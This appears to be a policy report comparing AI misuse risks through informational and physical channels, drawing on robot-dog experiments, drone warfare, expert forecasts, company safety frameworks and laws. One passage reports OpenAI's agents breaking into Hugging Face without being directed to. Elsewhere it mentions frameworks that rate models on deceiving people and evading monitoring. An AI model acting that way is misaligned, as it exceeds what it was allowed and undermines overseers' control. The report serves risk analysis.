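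The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It positioned the robot dog behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. Bringing back a rolling ball would have required it to repeatedly check where the ball was going and correct the dog's movement. People managed this after some practice controlling the dog manually. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers also programmed the dog to do it by itself, so the hardware was good enough.

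In the 2025 experiment, Claude mostly gave people code and advice, which falls under the informational channel. In the 2026 experiment, the model sent commands to the robot, which is close to the physical channel even though a person approved the commands. If models keep moving from helping operators to replacing them, the same task on the same robot will move from the informational channel to the physical one.

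We can learn little about drones in war from either experiment. The Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly ran software trained to recognise particular objects. Such software is far narrower than Claude and could follow a target better than Claude could follow a beach ball. An LLM company that tests only its own models for dangerous robotics skills would learn little about it. Project Fetch also involved no attempt to cause harm. It came closest to doing so by accident, when the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds after miscalculating the distance to the other team's table, but an organiser caught the dog in time.

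### Does the cost of machines limit the harm?

The main argument that the physical channel is the smaller one is that physical attacks are harder to scale. As Brundage and colleagues pointed out, software is much easier to copy than hardware. A thousand copies of the code from Project Fetch would fit on a cheap memory stick, while a thousand of the robot dogs would cost $16.9 million. The attacker also has to bring each machine within reach of its target, where someone may see it, stop it or trace it to its buyer.

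AI can't do much about these steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 0.3 chance of obtaining and preparing a drone unnoticed, a 0.5 chance of getting it close enough, and a 0.4 chance of hitting the target with an inexperienced pilot. The attempt then has a 6% chance of success. If AI raises the last chance to 0.8, the total rises to 12%, and even perfect aim would raise it only to 15%.

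Drones have become cheap and numerous. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites a figure from President Vladimir Putin, via Reuters, of 1.5 million drones produced in Russia in a year, or more than 4,000 a day. Putin said that Russia needed many more. If a computer that can pick targets adds a few hundred dollars to each drone, cost is no great obstacle to a state. People are already dying in drone attacks, while the worst outcomes in biology remain possibilities.

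Autonomy also lets an attacker fly more drones at once than they have pilots. Cheap drones alone don't allow this, because if each one needs a pilot, ten pilots can fly only ten at a time. When drones guide themselves, the number in the air depends on how many the attacker can prepare and launch. NDTV reports that Ukrainian developers are testing coordinated swarms, partly to reduce the burden on operators.

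This reply is convincing for states but much weaker for small groups. A government has factories, a budget and territory to launch from. A criminal gang may be able to afford a few drones, but it still has to collect explosives and avoid the police, and buying in bulk makes the gang easier to notice. The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different attackers. The physical channel should be large and growing when the attacker is an army, but the cost of machines matters more when it is a handful of people acting alone.

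Severity also differs. The harm from machines grows roughly in line with their number, because a drone can't copy itself. If every successful drone killed three people, as in Zaporizhzhia, a million deaths would take more than 330,000 successful attacks. Russia builds enough drones in a year to make that number imaginable, but no small group does. One release of a contagious disease could kill as many people. This comparison assumes that the drones attack people directly. A few drones that disabled a power station or closed a major airport could affect far more people than they hit.

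The limits are likely to weaken as technology spreads from armies to civilian markets, though not equally for every machine. Flying drones are ahead because the air has few obstacles and an attacker may need only a short flight. Walking robots must cope with stairs, mud, doors and people. Perlo and colleagues report that by 2025 robots had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little preparation, but companies were only slowly pairing the best models with hardware good enough to use them. They also describe a "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation fail to act as intended in the real world.

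Humanoid robots are therefore a weak basis for near-term estimates. Completing a half-marathon shows that a robot can keep moving along a known route, but a robot useful to an attacker would have to work in an unfamiliar place where people might block it or push it over. A human shape could let a robot use tools and buildings made for people. Until robots can do that dependably, an attacker who wants a machine has simpler and cheaper options, most of which people still operate.

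## Forecasts and expert surveys

Nobody has data on how often AI leads to a man-made epidemic or a national blackout, so people usually ask specialists to estimate the probability. Specialists can weigh trials, incidents and history together, but their estimates can rarely be checked. The Active Site laboratory trial is an exception, because forecasters predicted the results before they came in.

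### Predictions of the Active Site trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The main question was what percentage of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. These were the median answers:

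| Who answered | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists presumably knew the work best, yet their predictions were the furthest from the result. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than biologists.

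The virologists also predicted uplift more accurately than absolute success rates. Their two medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial's pooled estimate across all five tasks was 1.42. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person expected, but the virologists seem to have misjudged mainly the novices rather than the LLMs.

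### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

The Institute also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

The 0.3% covers all "human-caused" outbreaks, both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, whether or not they involved AI. Someone who gave that answer should therefore put the chance of an AI-assisted attack on this scale below 0.3%.

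Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The Institute then asked people how they would estimate outbreak risk if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models and got different results. If 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues summarise as a fivefold uplift accompanied by a doubling of risk. If half the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

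The gap between fivefold and twofold reflects something about the steps after the laboratory work, but their difficulty alone doesn't explain it. In the chain model, a fivefold gain at one step is a fivefold gain overall, so a smaller rise means that another part of the forecast doesn't grow with novices' skill.

Perhaps much of the risk doesn't come from novices. Suppose that a third of it rises in proportion to novices' success and that the rest, from accidents, governments and trained biologists, stays the same. A fivefold uplift would then multiply the total risk by 2.3 (2/3 + 5/3), raising it from 0.3% to 0.7%. A tenfold uplift would multiply it by 4, to 1.2%, which is close to the forecasters' 1.3%. This arithmetic fits the forecasters' answers well, though they may not have reasoned this way.

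Another possibility is that the steps aren't independent. People who can do the laboratory work only with an LLM's help may be worse than others at obtaining materials, keeping a plot secret or causing an infection to spread. Forecasters may also have doubted that success in a stocked laboratory would carry over to a real plot. Their other answers suggest that they expected the effect to weaken somewhat between laboratory work and an outbreak. They saw a strong link between the trial's tasks and a novice's ability to produce a complete virus over several months, but a weaker link between the tasks and an outbreak. After the disappointing results, they lowered their estimates of that ability notably more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

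The twofold figure could also overstate what better instructions for novices would do by themselves. A fivefold uplift in a trial would be a sign that AI had improved in general, including at helping trained people, and forecasters may have raised their estimates partly for that reason.

An increase in the annual risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% still matters. If it persisted, it would mean about one more outbreak every 250 years. If each additional outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would average 400 more deaths a year.

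Few of the forecasters expected anything like a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with LLMs would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Three-quarters expected 15% or less even in 2030. Parry and colleagues caution that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

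### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The outbreak question covers one kind of disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 areas of AI risk. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can revise their own in later rounds.

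Participants rated only the areas they knew about, so each area received between 34 and 163 ratings. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked them how likely each level of harm from a given risk was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)", assuming "Business as Usual". Each person divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

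On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and all 24 more than 5%. These five had the highest expected severity:

| Risk area | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | With "pragmatic" safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
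| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of the five areas means little because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The intervals show the uncertainty about the average answer, not the range of individual opinions. Saeri and colleagues report means rather than medians, and they acknowledge that participants disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. As a hypothetical example, if 80 out of 100 people said 5% and the other 20 said 85%, the mean would be 21%, which nobody believes, while the median would be 5%.

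Three of the 24 areas concern deliberate misuse: weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation, surveillance and influence; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Weapons and cyberattacks was also the most common choice when the whole panel picked up to three risks that most concerned them, at 26.8%. Disinformation and influence came third, at 22.1%, but was not among the five most severe areas. Fraud was in neither top five, although participants thought the financial sector was highly vulnerable to it. The "false information" in the table covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, so it isn't misuse.

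The fraud result is less reassuring than it seems. The area ranges from plagiarism to blackmail and sexual imagery, and most of these harm one victim at a time. Such harm ranks low on a scale that runs up to a million deaths, even if it happens every day.

### Why the study can't divide risk by channel

None of the 24 areas isolates robots, drones, vehicles or other physical systems. The weapons and cyberattacks area covers malicious software, explosives, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same 21% therefore covers both an LLM that helps write malware and a program that steers a drone into a crowd. Participants could have given that answer because of drones alone, or without thinking about drones, so the study cannot show how much of the risk comes through each channel.

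Adding areas together doesn't help, because "dangerous capabilities" includes unintended harm as well as abilities that people could misuse for weapons and hacking. Saeri and colleagues also say that AI help with a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both areas, so the 21.5% and the 21.0% partly cover the same events.

In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports that Peter Slattery, a co-author of the survey, thinks weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is good at coding and most modern infrastructure runs on software. That points towards the informational channel, but it is one researcher's reading of the ratings, and the survey did not divide participants' 21% between hacking and other weapons.

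The study's participants rated the information sector among the most vulnerable economic sectors. "Information" here means industries such as publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. The sector ratings describe who may suffer harm and don't distinguish the channels through which AI contributes to it. A hacked water utility would fall under "trade, transportation and utilities", even though the attack came through the informational channel.

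A survey comparing the channels would need separate questions about AI that supplies information and AI that steers a machine, with the same threshold of harm for both. It would also need a rule for cases that involve both channels. If an LLM designed a drone's software and the software then chose the target, two participants could assign the same deaths to different channels.

The study gives a rough estimate of what safeguards might achieve. Participants thought "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations would reduce the chance of catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify those efforts, and acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies. A government choosing between screening DNA orders, protecting water systems and detecting drones can't tell from this estimate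 which would account for the reduction.

### What counts as catastrophic, and as AI's doing

Expert estimates of catastrophic risk depend on how a survey defines catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% risk of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But MIT FutureTech instructed participants to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, the top rating.

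Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Even the higher threshold is fairly easy to reach if losses can accumulate, since $20 billion a year for five years would be enough. One participant, writing about false information, doubted that anyone could keep the damage below $100 billion over five years. That participant was evidently adding up many separate losses, while another might have pictured a single disaster.

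Definitions also explain why the two studies give such different figures. An annual risk of 0.3% amounts to about 1.5% over five years, while the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 21%. The outbreak question covered one type of event and required either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The Delphi area covered many types of attack and had a financial threshold of $100 billion, so the same person could consistently give both answers.

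It is also unclear how much of the harm participants attributed to AI. One asked whether the survey meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI (marginal risk). Vasco Grilo, a reader, raised a similar doubt when Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results. Grilo suggested that if the probabilities would hardly change when people counted every cause, AI might simply have become associated with risks that it hadn't increased.

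The same problem came up in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters. Some respondents thought AI would be so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI routes substantial risks. Two people who agree about the chance of a major cyberattack could still disagree about AI's share of the risk if one counts any attack in which someone used an LLM and the other counts only attacks that needed one.

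### Shared assumptions, willing participants and old forecasts

Averaging many answers cancels out individual errors, but not the errors that everyone shares. Both studies showed people one another's answers between rounds, and Parry and colleagues found that estimates of outbreak risk converged to a much narrower range. People probably converged partly because they learned the trial's results and partly because they saw what others thought. Agreement that comes from seeing others' answers may make a forecast look more certain without making it more accurate.

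Shared causes also make the Delphi results hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the risks were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be only slightly above the largest figure for any one risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

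The people who answer such surveys may be unusually worried, since someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated has less reason to spend hours rating it. The Delphi team invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Their own panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people chosen for accurate forecasts.

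It is hard to tell whether all the estimates should be lowered for this reason, because rare events offer few chances to check forecasts. If 2028 passes without a major outbreak, forecasts of 1% and 0.005% will both look correct. Parry and colleagues tried to address this by examining the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, somewhat below the 0.3% for everyone. But people who were good at predicting laboratory results were not much closer to agreement about epidemics, and the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

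The Delphi figures also predate the main evidence on AI and hacking. One participant, cited in a summary shown to the group, thought that by 2030 models might complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own, making sustained attacks on infrastructure possible. About five months after the final round, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AI agents have since beaten the better-defended Zero Energy range, and US agencies have reported AI-written scripts aimed at industrial controllers.

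A panel asked today would probably give cyberattacks a higher probability, but how much the estimate of catastrophe should rise is less clear. The ranges had no human defenders, and most of July's attacks on US water systems did little damage. Axios discussed the Delphi results alongside a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in shows what agents can do, but it wasn't misuse, because nobody had directed them to attack.

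Newer surveys can become outdated just as quickly. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the UK or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order counts as the event they forecast only if suspending access for some users is a restriction on an "initial public release".

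## How official assessments, company rules and laws weigh the channels

AI companies and governments have to decide which dangers to test for before forecasters agree on how likely those dangers are. Many express their decisions as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. One example is the point where a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

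Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Crossing a framework's threshold usually means stricter filters and better protection against theft of the model, but it can also mean stopping work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares older versions of 12 company policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development.

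### What each document covers

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary framework and another one written to satisfy the law, and the two don't cover the same risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law.

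Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company's compliance framework for California covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the previous version's thresholds as levels of uplift for CBRN and cyber risks, plus an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April revision added an earlier warning level in some areas and merged the two areas that concern AI's own behaviour and AI research.

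The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state has amended to follow California's definitions closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

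| Document | Biological and chemical help | Cyberattack | Manipulation or fraud | Robots or other physical systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes | Yes | Both | No heading |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Manipulation | Not a named risk, but an ability to consider |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Left to other policies | No category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Three tiers | Manipulation, with no tiers yet | One clause, on making biological threats |
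| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Two thresholds | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, exploratory | No threshold |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help with a weapon | Attacks by AI without meaningful human oversight | Theft or extortion by such an AI | Murder or assault by such an AI |
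| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's |

Every document covers AI help with biological weapons. Only the International AI Safety Report gives ordinary fraud its own heading, although fraud is among the best-documented harms from AI. The EU code's definition of "harmful manipulation" concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so a scam that empties one pensioner's bank account would not normally count.

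The agreement on biology across nine rows is weaker evidence than nine independent judgements would be, because the documents borrow from one another. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic then wrote new frameworks to comply with those laws. Much of the table may therefore reflect a few early judgements by the same community of specialists.

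The differences between each company's two documents are more informative. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its legal framework. The EU code names manipulation as a risk, and this presumably explains its return better than a change of mind does, since OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

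Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, even though its models have completed some of AISI's simulated attacks. The policy defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harm, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's SB 53 sets a much lower bar, covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could therefore count as catastrophic under the law but not under the policy. Still, the company doesn't seem to regard hacking as minor, since its June 2026 proposal for regulation, which argues for mandatory testing, includes offensive cyber operations as one of four risk categories (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the other three as biological weapons, loss of control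 and AI that automates its own research, so the proposal's categories don't include robots or fraud.

### Is there a threshold for controlling machines?

None of these company frameworks has a general threshold for steering drones, robots or vehicles. The closest is one of the two conditions for the top CBRN tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A model meets it if people can connect the model to equipment and have it complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention". An AI that ran a laboratory in this way would belong to the physical channel. A model that needed a person for even one manual step would not meet this condition, but it could still reach the tier by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

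Anthropic's policy mentions robotics once, in a list of fields where fully automated research could upset the balance of power between countries. A model that invents a better robot is supplying information. Anthropic's evaluations for this automated research threshold currently cover only research on AI itself. Google DeepMind develops models for controlling robots, so a lack of interest in the technology can't explain why its framework has no threshold for it.

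The EU code goes somewhat further. It lists the ability to control physical systems among the model capabilities that companies should consider when they look for risks beyond the four it names. Companies must therefore consider this capability, but the code sets no level at which they must act.

SB 53 covers harm done through machines differently. Besides help with CBRN weapons, its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI that acts with no meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a user told a general model to fly drones into a crowd and left it to work alone, and more than 50 people died or were seriously injured, the incident would seem to fit.

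That wording doesn't necessarily lead to a test of how well a model can fly. OpenAI places such crimes under loss of control, and its tiers for that risk measure how independently a model works, how well it deceives people and whether it can evade monitoring. A model's tier therefore doesn't depend on how well it can steer a drone or anything else.

The same clause covers only part of the cyber risk. People directed the AI-assisted attack on the water utility in Monterrey, so a similar attack would probably fall outside SB 53's definition even if it did enormous damage. OpenAI's framework is broader on cyber risk because it includes helping people carry out large attacks as well as attacks that a model runs alone.

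### Why the frameworks put information first

The most common justification is severity. OpenAI builds its CBRN safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes testing for biology because the potential harm is greater. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, far more than any small group could do with drones.

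But severity doesn't explain why nuclear weapons get less attention than biological ones. OpenAI's voluntary framework puts nuclear and radiological risks in a "research" category, for areas that don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking. In its legal framework, the company says that the necessary knowledge is extensive and classified, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. So the physical steps do lower a risk's priority when OpenAI considers them hard enough. The dispute over tacit knowledge therefore matters to the ranking, because if hands-on biology were as great an obstacle as obtaining fissile material, the same reasoning would lower biology's priority.

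Expert advice is also easier to copy than equipment. Once a model has learned to give such advice, its developer can offer it to one more user at almost no cost. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems each week in early 2026. If one user in 10 million (an invented figure) wanted to cause mass harm, at least 70 such people would have access to the same expert advice. Software that steers a drone can spread just as fast, but each of them would still need a drone.

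A developer also has more control over the informational channel than the physical one. It can filter a model's answers, close an account and protect the model from theft, but it can't stop a drone that runs somebody else's program. It makes sense for rules aimed at AI companies to concentrate on what those companies control, so a list of thresholds shouldn't be read as a ranking of all the dangers from AI.

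OpenAI's selection criteria add a further bias towards risks that are easy to test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Fraud and manipulation fit these criteria less well, because fraud is old and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, while manipulation is hard to measure. Measurability is a practical requirement, since a company can't enforce a threshold without a way to tell when a model has crossed it, but it is unrelated to how much harm a risk could cause. OpenAI's research categories reduce this bias by keeping some severe but poorly understood risks under study.

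The International AI Safety Report leaves out robots partly because of its scope, so the omission is not a finding that they are less dangerous. The report covers general-purpose AI and "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI ability, a narrower focus than in the 2025 edition. A purpose-built targeting program like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone would be outside that scope however many people it killed.

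### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, before it had established that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar step for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year because pre-release tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

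Anthropic's protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions. The company also pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and it has tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Its current policy promises to maintain or improve all of these measures.

The reason for acting without proof is that quick tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. If a model can't answer written questions about virology, it is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work, so a low score is fairly reassuring. A high score is ambiguous because the real task is harder than the test. OpenAI says in its legal framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that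 passing them does not prove that it has. By 2025 the leading models were scoring too well for the tests to rule out the danger, and a proper laboratory trial would have taken far longer than the weeks available before a release.

A simple calculation shows when precaution is worthwhile. Suppose safeguards have a downside of 1 unit, in lost usefulness and expense, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause 100 units of expected harm (both figures are invented). If the safeguards prevent all of the harm, they are worth using whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If they prevent only half of it, the threshold is 2%. A company that demanded strong evidence of danger before acting would wait much too long, provided the harm really is that large compared with the downside of safeguards.

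Filters hinder legitimate users more in some fields than in others. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a biology filter inconveniences relatively few people. But network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a strict cyber filter could leave them worse protected.

Later evidence on the 2025 decision is mixed. The Active Site trial, which used models of that generation without their usual filters, suggests that novices posed less danger than the companies feared. But the trial couldn't rule out that the models doubled novices' success rate, and its results came after the models' release. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

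OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In this case the evidence arrived in less than four weeks and supported the precaution. The precaution has included new monitoring of all of Astra's tool use since 7 August, which Constantin reports adds roughly 20% to the computing required.

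"Cannot rule out" works poorly as a permanent rule because, if every strong new model scores too well for an all-clear, the threshold stops distinguishing between models and everything depends on the quality of the safeguards. Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, it replaced its system of fixed safety levels with a requirement for reasoned arguments about risk. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now describes its most ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that it can't promise to follow alone.

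The Future of Life Institute found that the risk indicators in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were mostly qualitative and had no clear link to particular tests or scores. This flexibility lets a company respond to a danger that its tests missed, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's decision that a model hasn't crossed a threshold.

### Information that is already public

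SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if it is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This protects a developer whose chatbot repeats information from a textbook. The exclusion matters mostly for biology and chemistry, because it covers only information, and an agent that breaks into a network is also taking action.

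The statute doesn't settle what counts as a "substantially similar form". Suppose the facts that someone needs are scattered across 40 scientific papers, two of which are wrong. An LLM collects the facts, leaves out the mistakes and explains the result in plain language. The explanation wasn't public, although each fact in it was. One could argue that the form is similar because the user could have read the papers, or that it is quite different because a novice could not have found them or told which to trust.

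There is good reason to count collecting and explaining public information as uplift. Bostrom's attention hazard describes how merely pointing to important public facts can be dangerous. In Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise, LLMs gave no significant advantage once everyone had the main paper, which suggests that finding the right source is a large part of the help.

OpenAI's lowest CBRN tier includes a model that gathers public information within a field but offers little advantage over a search engine, or only minor uplift to experts. The next tier includes information that is hard for a non-specialist to obtain from the open internet or manuals and that resembles what an expert would say in conversation. A model can reach this higher tier without revealing any secret facts, because the tiers differ in what the help allows a novice to do. The EU code has a similar effect, since a model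 can significantly lower the barriers to a weapon by explaining public facts well.

The opposing argument is that if any clear explanation of a public fact counted as a contribution to catastrophe, developers would have a reason to make their models worse at teaching. Nearly all biology is public, and most people who ask about it are students, patients and scientists. A filter that blocks what anyone can find in two minutes also does little for safety. The exclusion is sensible for such cases, but it works less well when a model provides the kind of help that would otherwise take a knowledgeable colleague.

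The baseline for measuring a model's help also matters. SB 53 excludes only information available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its chatbot's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. OpenAI compares a novice's success with what was possible using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

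These fixed dates prevent risk from growing unnoticed. Suppose each of five successive models makes novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the last. Each model looks only slightly worse than its predecessor, but the fifth makes success about 2.5 times as likely as it was before the first (1.2^5). A company that looked only at marginal risk could approve all five. Anthropic's policy allows arguments based on marginal risk, but if one plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

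According to Anthropic's summary, SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers can face fines if they break the commitments in their own frameworks. The law doesn't ban dangerous models, so the exclusion mostly affects what companies have to assess and report. A company can still block public information.

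### Where the physical channel has its own rules

Governments regulated machines long before they regulated LLMs, and most of the rules for the physical channel depend on the type of machine.

Product safety law requires manufacturers to make robots safe before selling them. EU machinery rules require a hazard assessment that includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Unlike misuse in AI safety, this mainly means predictable human behaviour, such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed part, rather than deliberate attempts to hurt someone. The EU's newer Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, also requires protection against some malicious interference with a machine's controls.

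Vehicle rules deal more directly with hijacking. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU, Japan and others apply, requires carmakers to show they can manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life before they get approval to sell it. The rule applies whether or not a hacker uses an LLM, because the carmaker has to protect the same systems either way.

Drone rules focus on the operator and the flight. The United States and the EU require many operators to register and many drones to broadcast their identity and location. Pilots must generally keep the aircraft in sight unless they have permission not to. These measures help police tell a careless hobbyist's drone from an unknown one, but someone planning an attack can ignore them all, for example by building a drone that doesn't broadcast.

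The law of war applies to armies. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Each state does this check itself, usually in private. Russia is a party to the protocol, but its drones continue to kill civilians in Ukraine.

The main AI laws largely exclude military uses of AI by design, although these account for the most recorded deaths in the physical channel. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government. These limits have a practical basis, since Californian officials have no power over a Russian drone factory. The absence of drones from SB 53 is therefore not evidence of how dangerous lawmakers consider them.

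### When a general model controls a machine

The division works reasonably well when a machine runs software that its manufacturer chose, because the manufacturer tests the whole product and someone is responsible for it. It works less well when a customer buys a robot and then connects a general-purpose model to it, as Anthropic's researchers did with a robot dog in Project Fetch.

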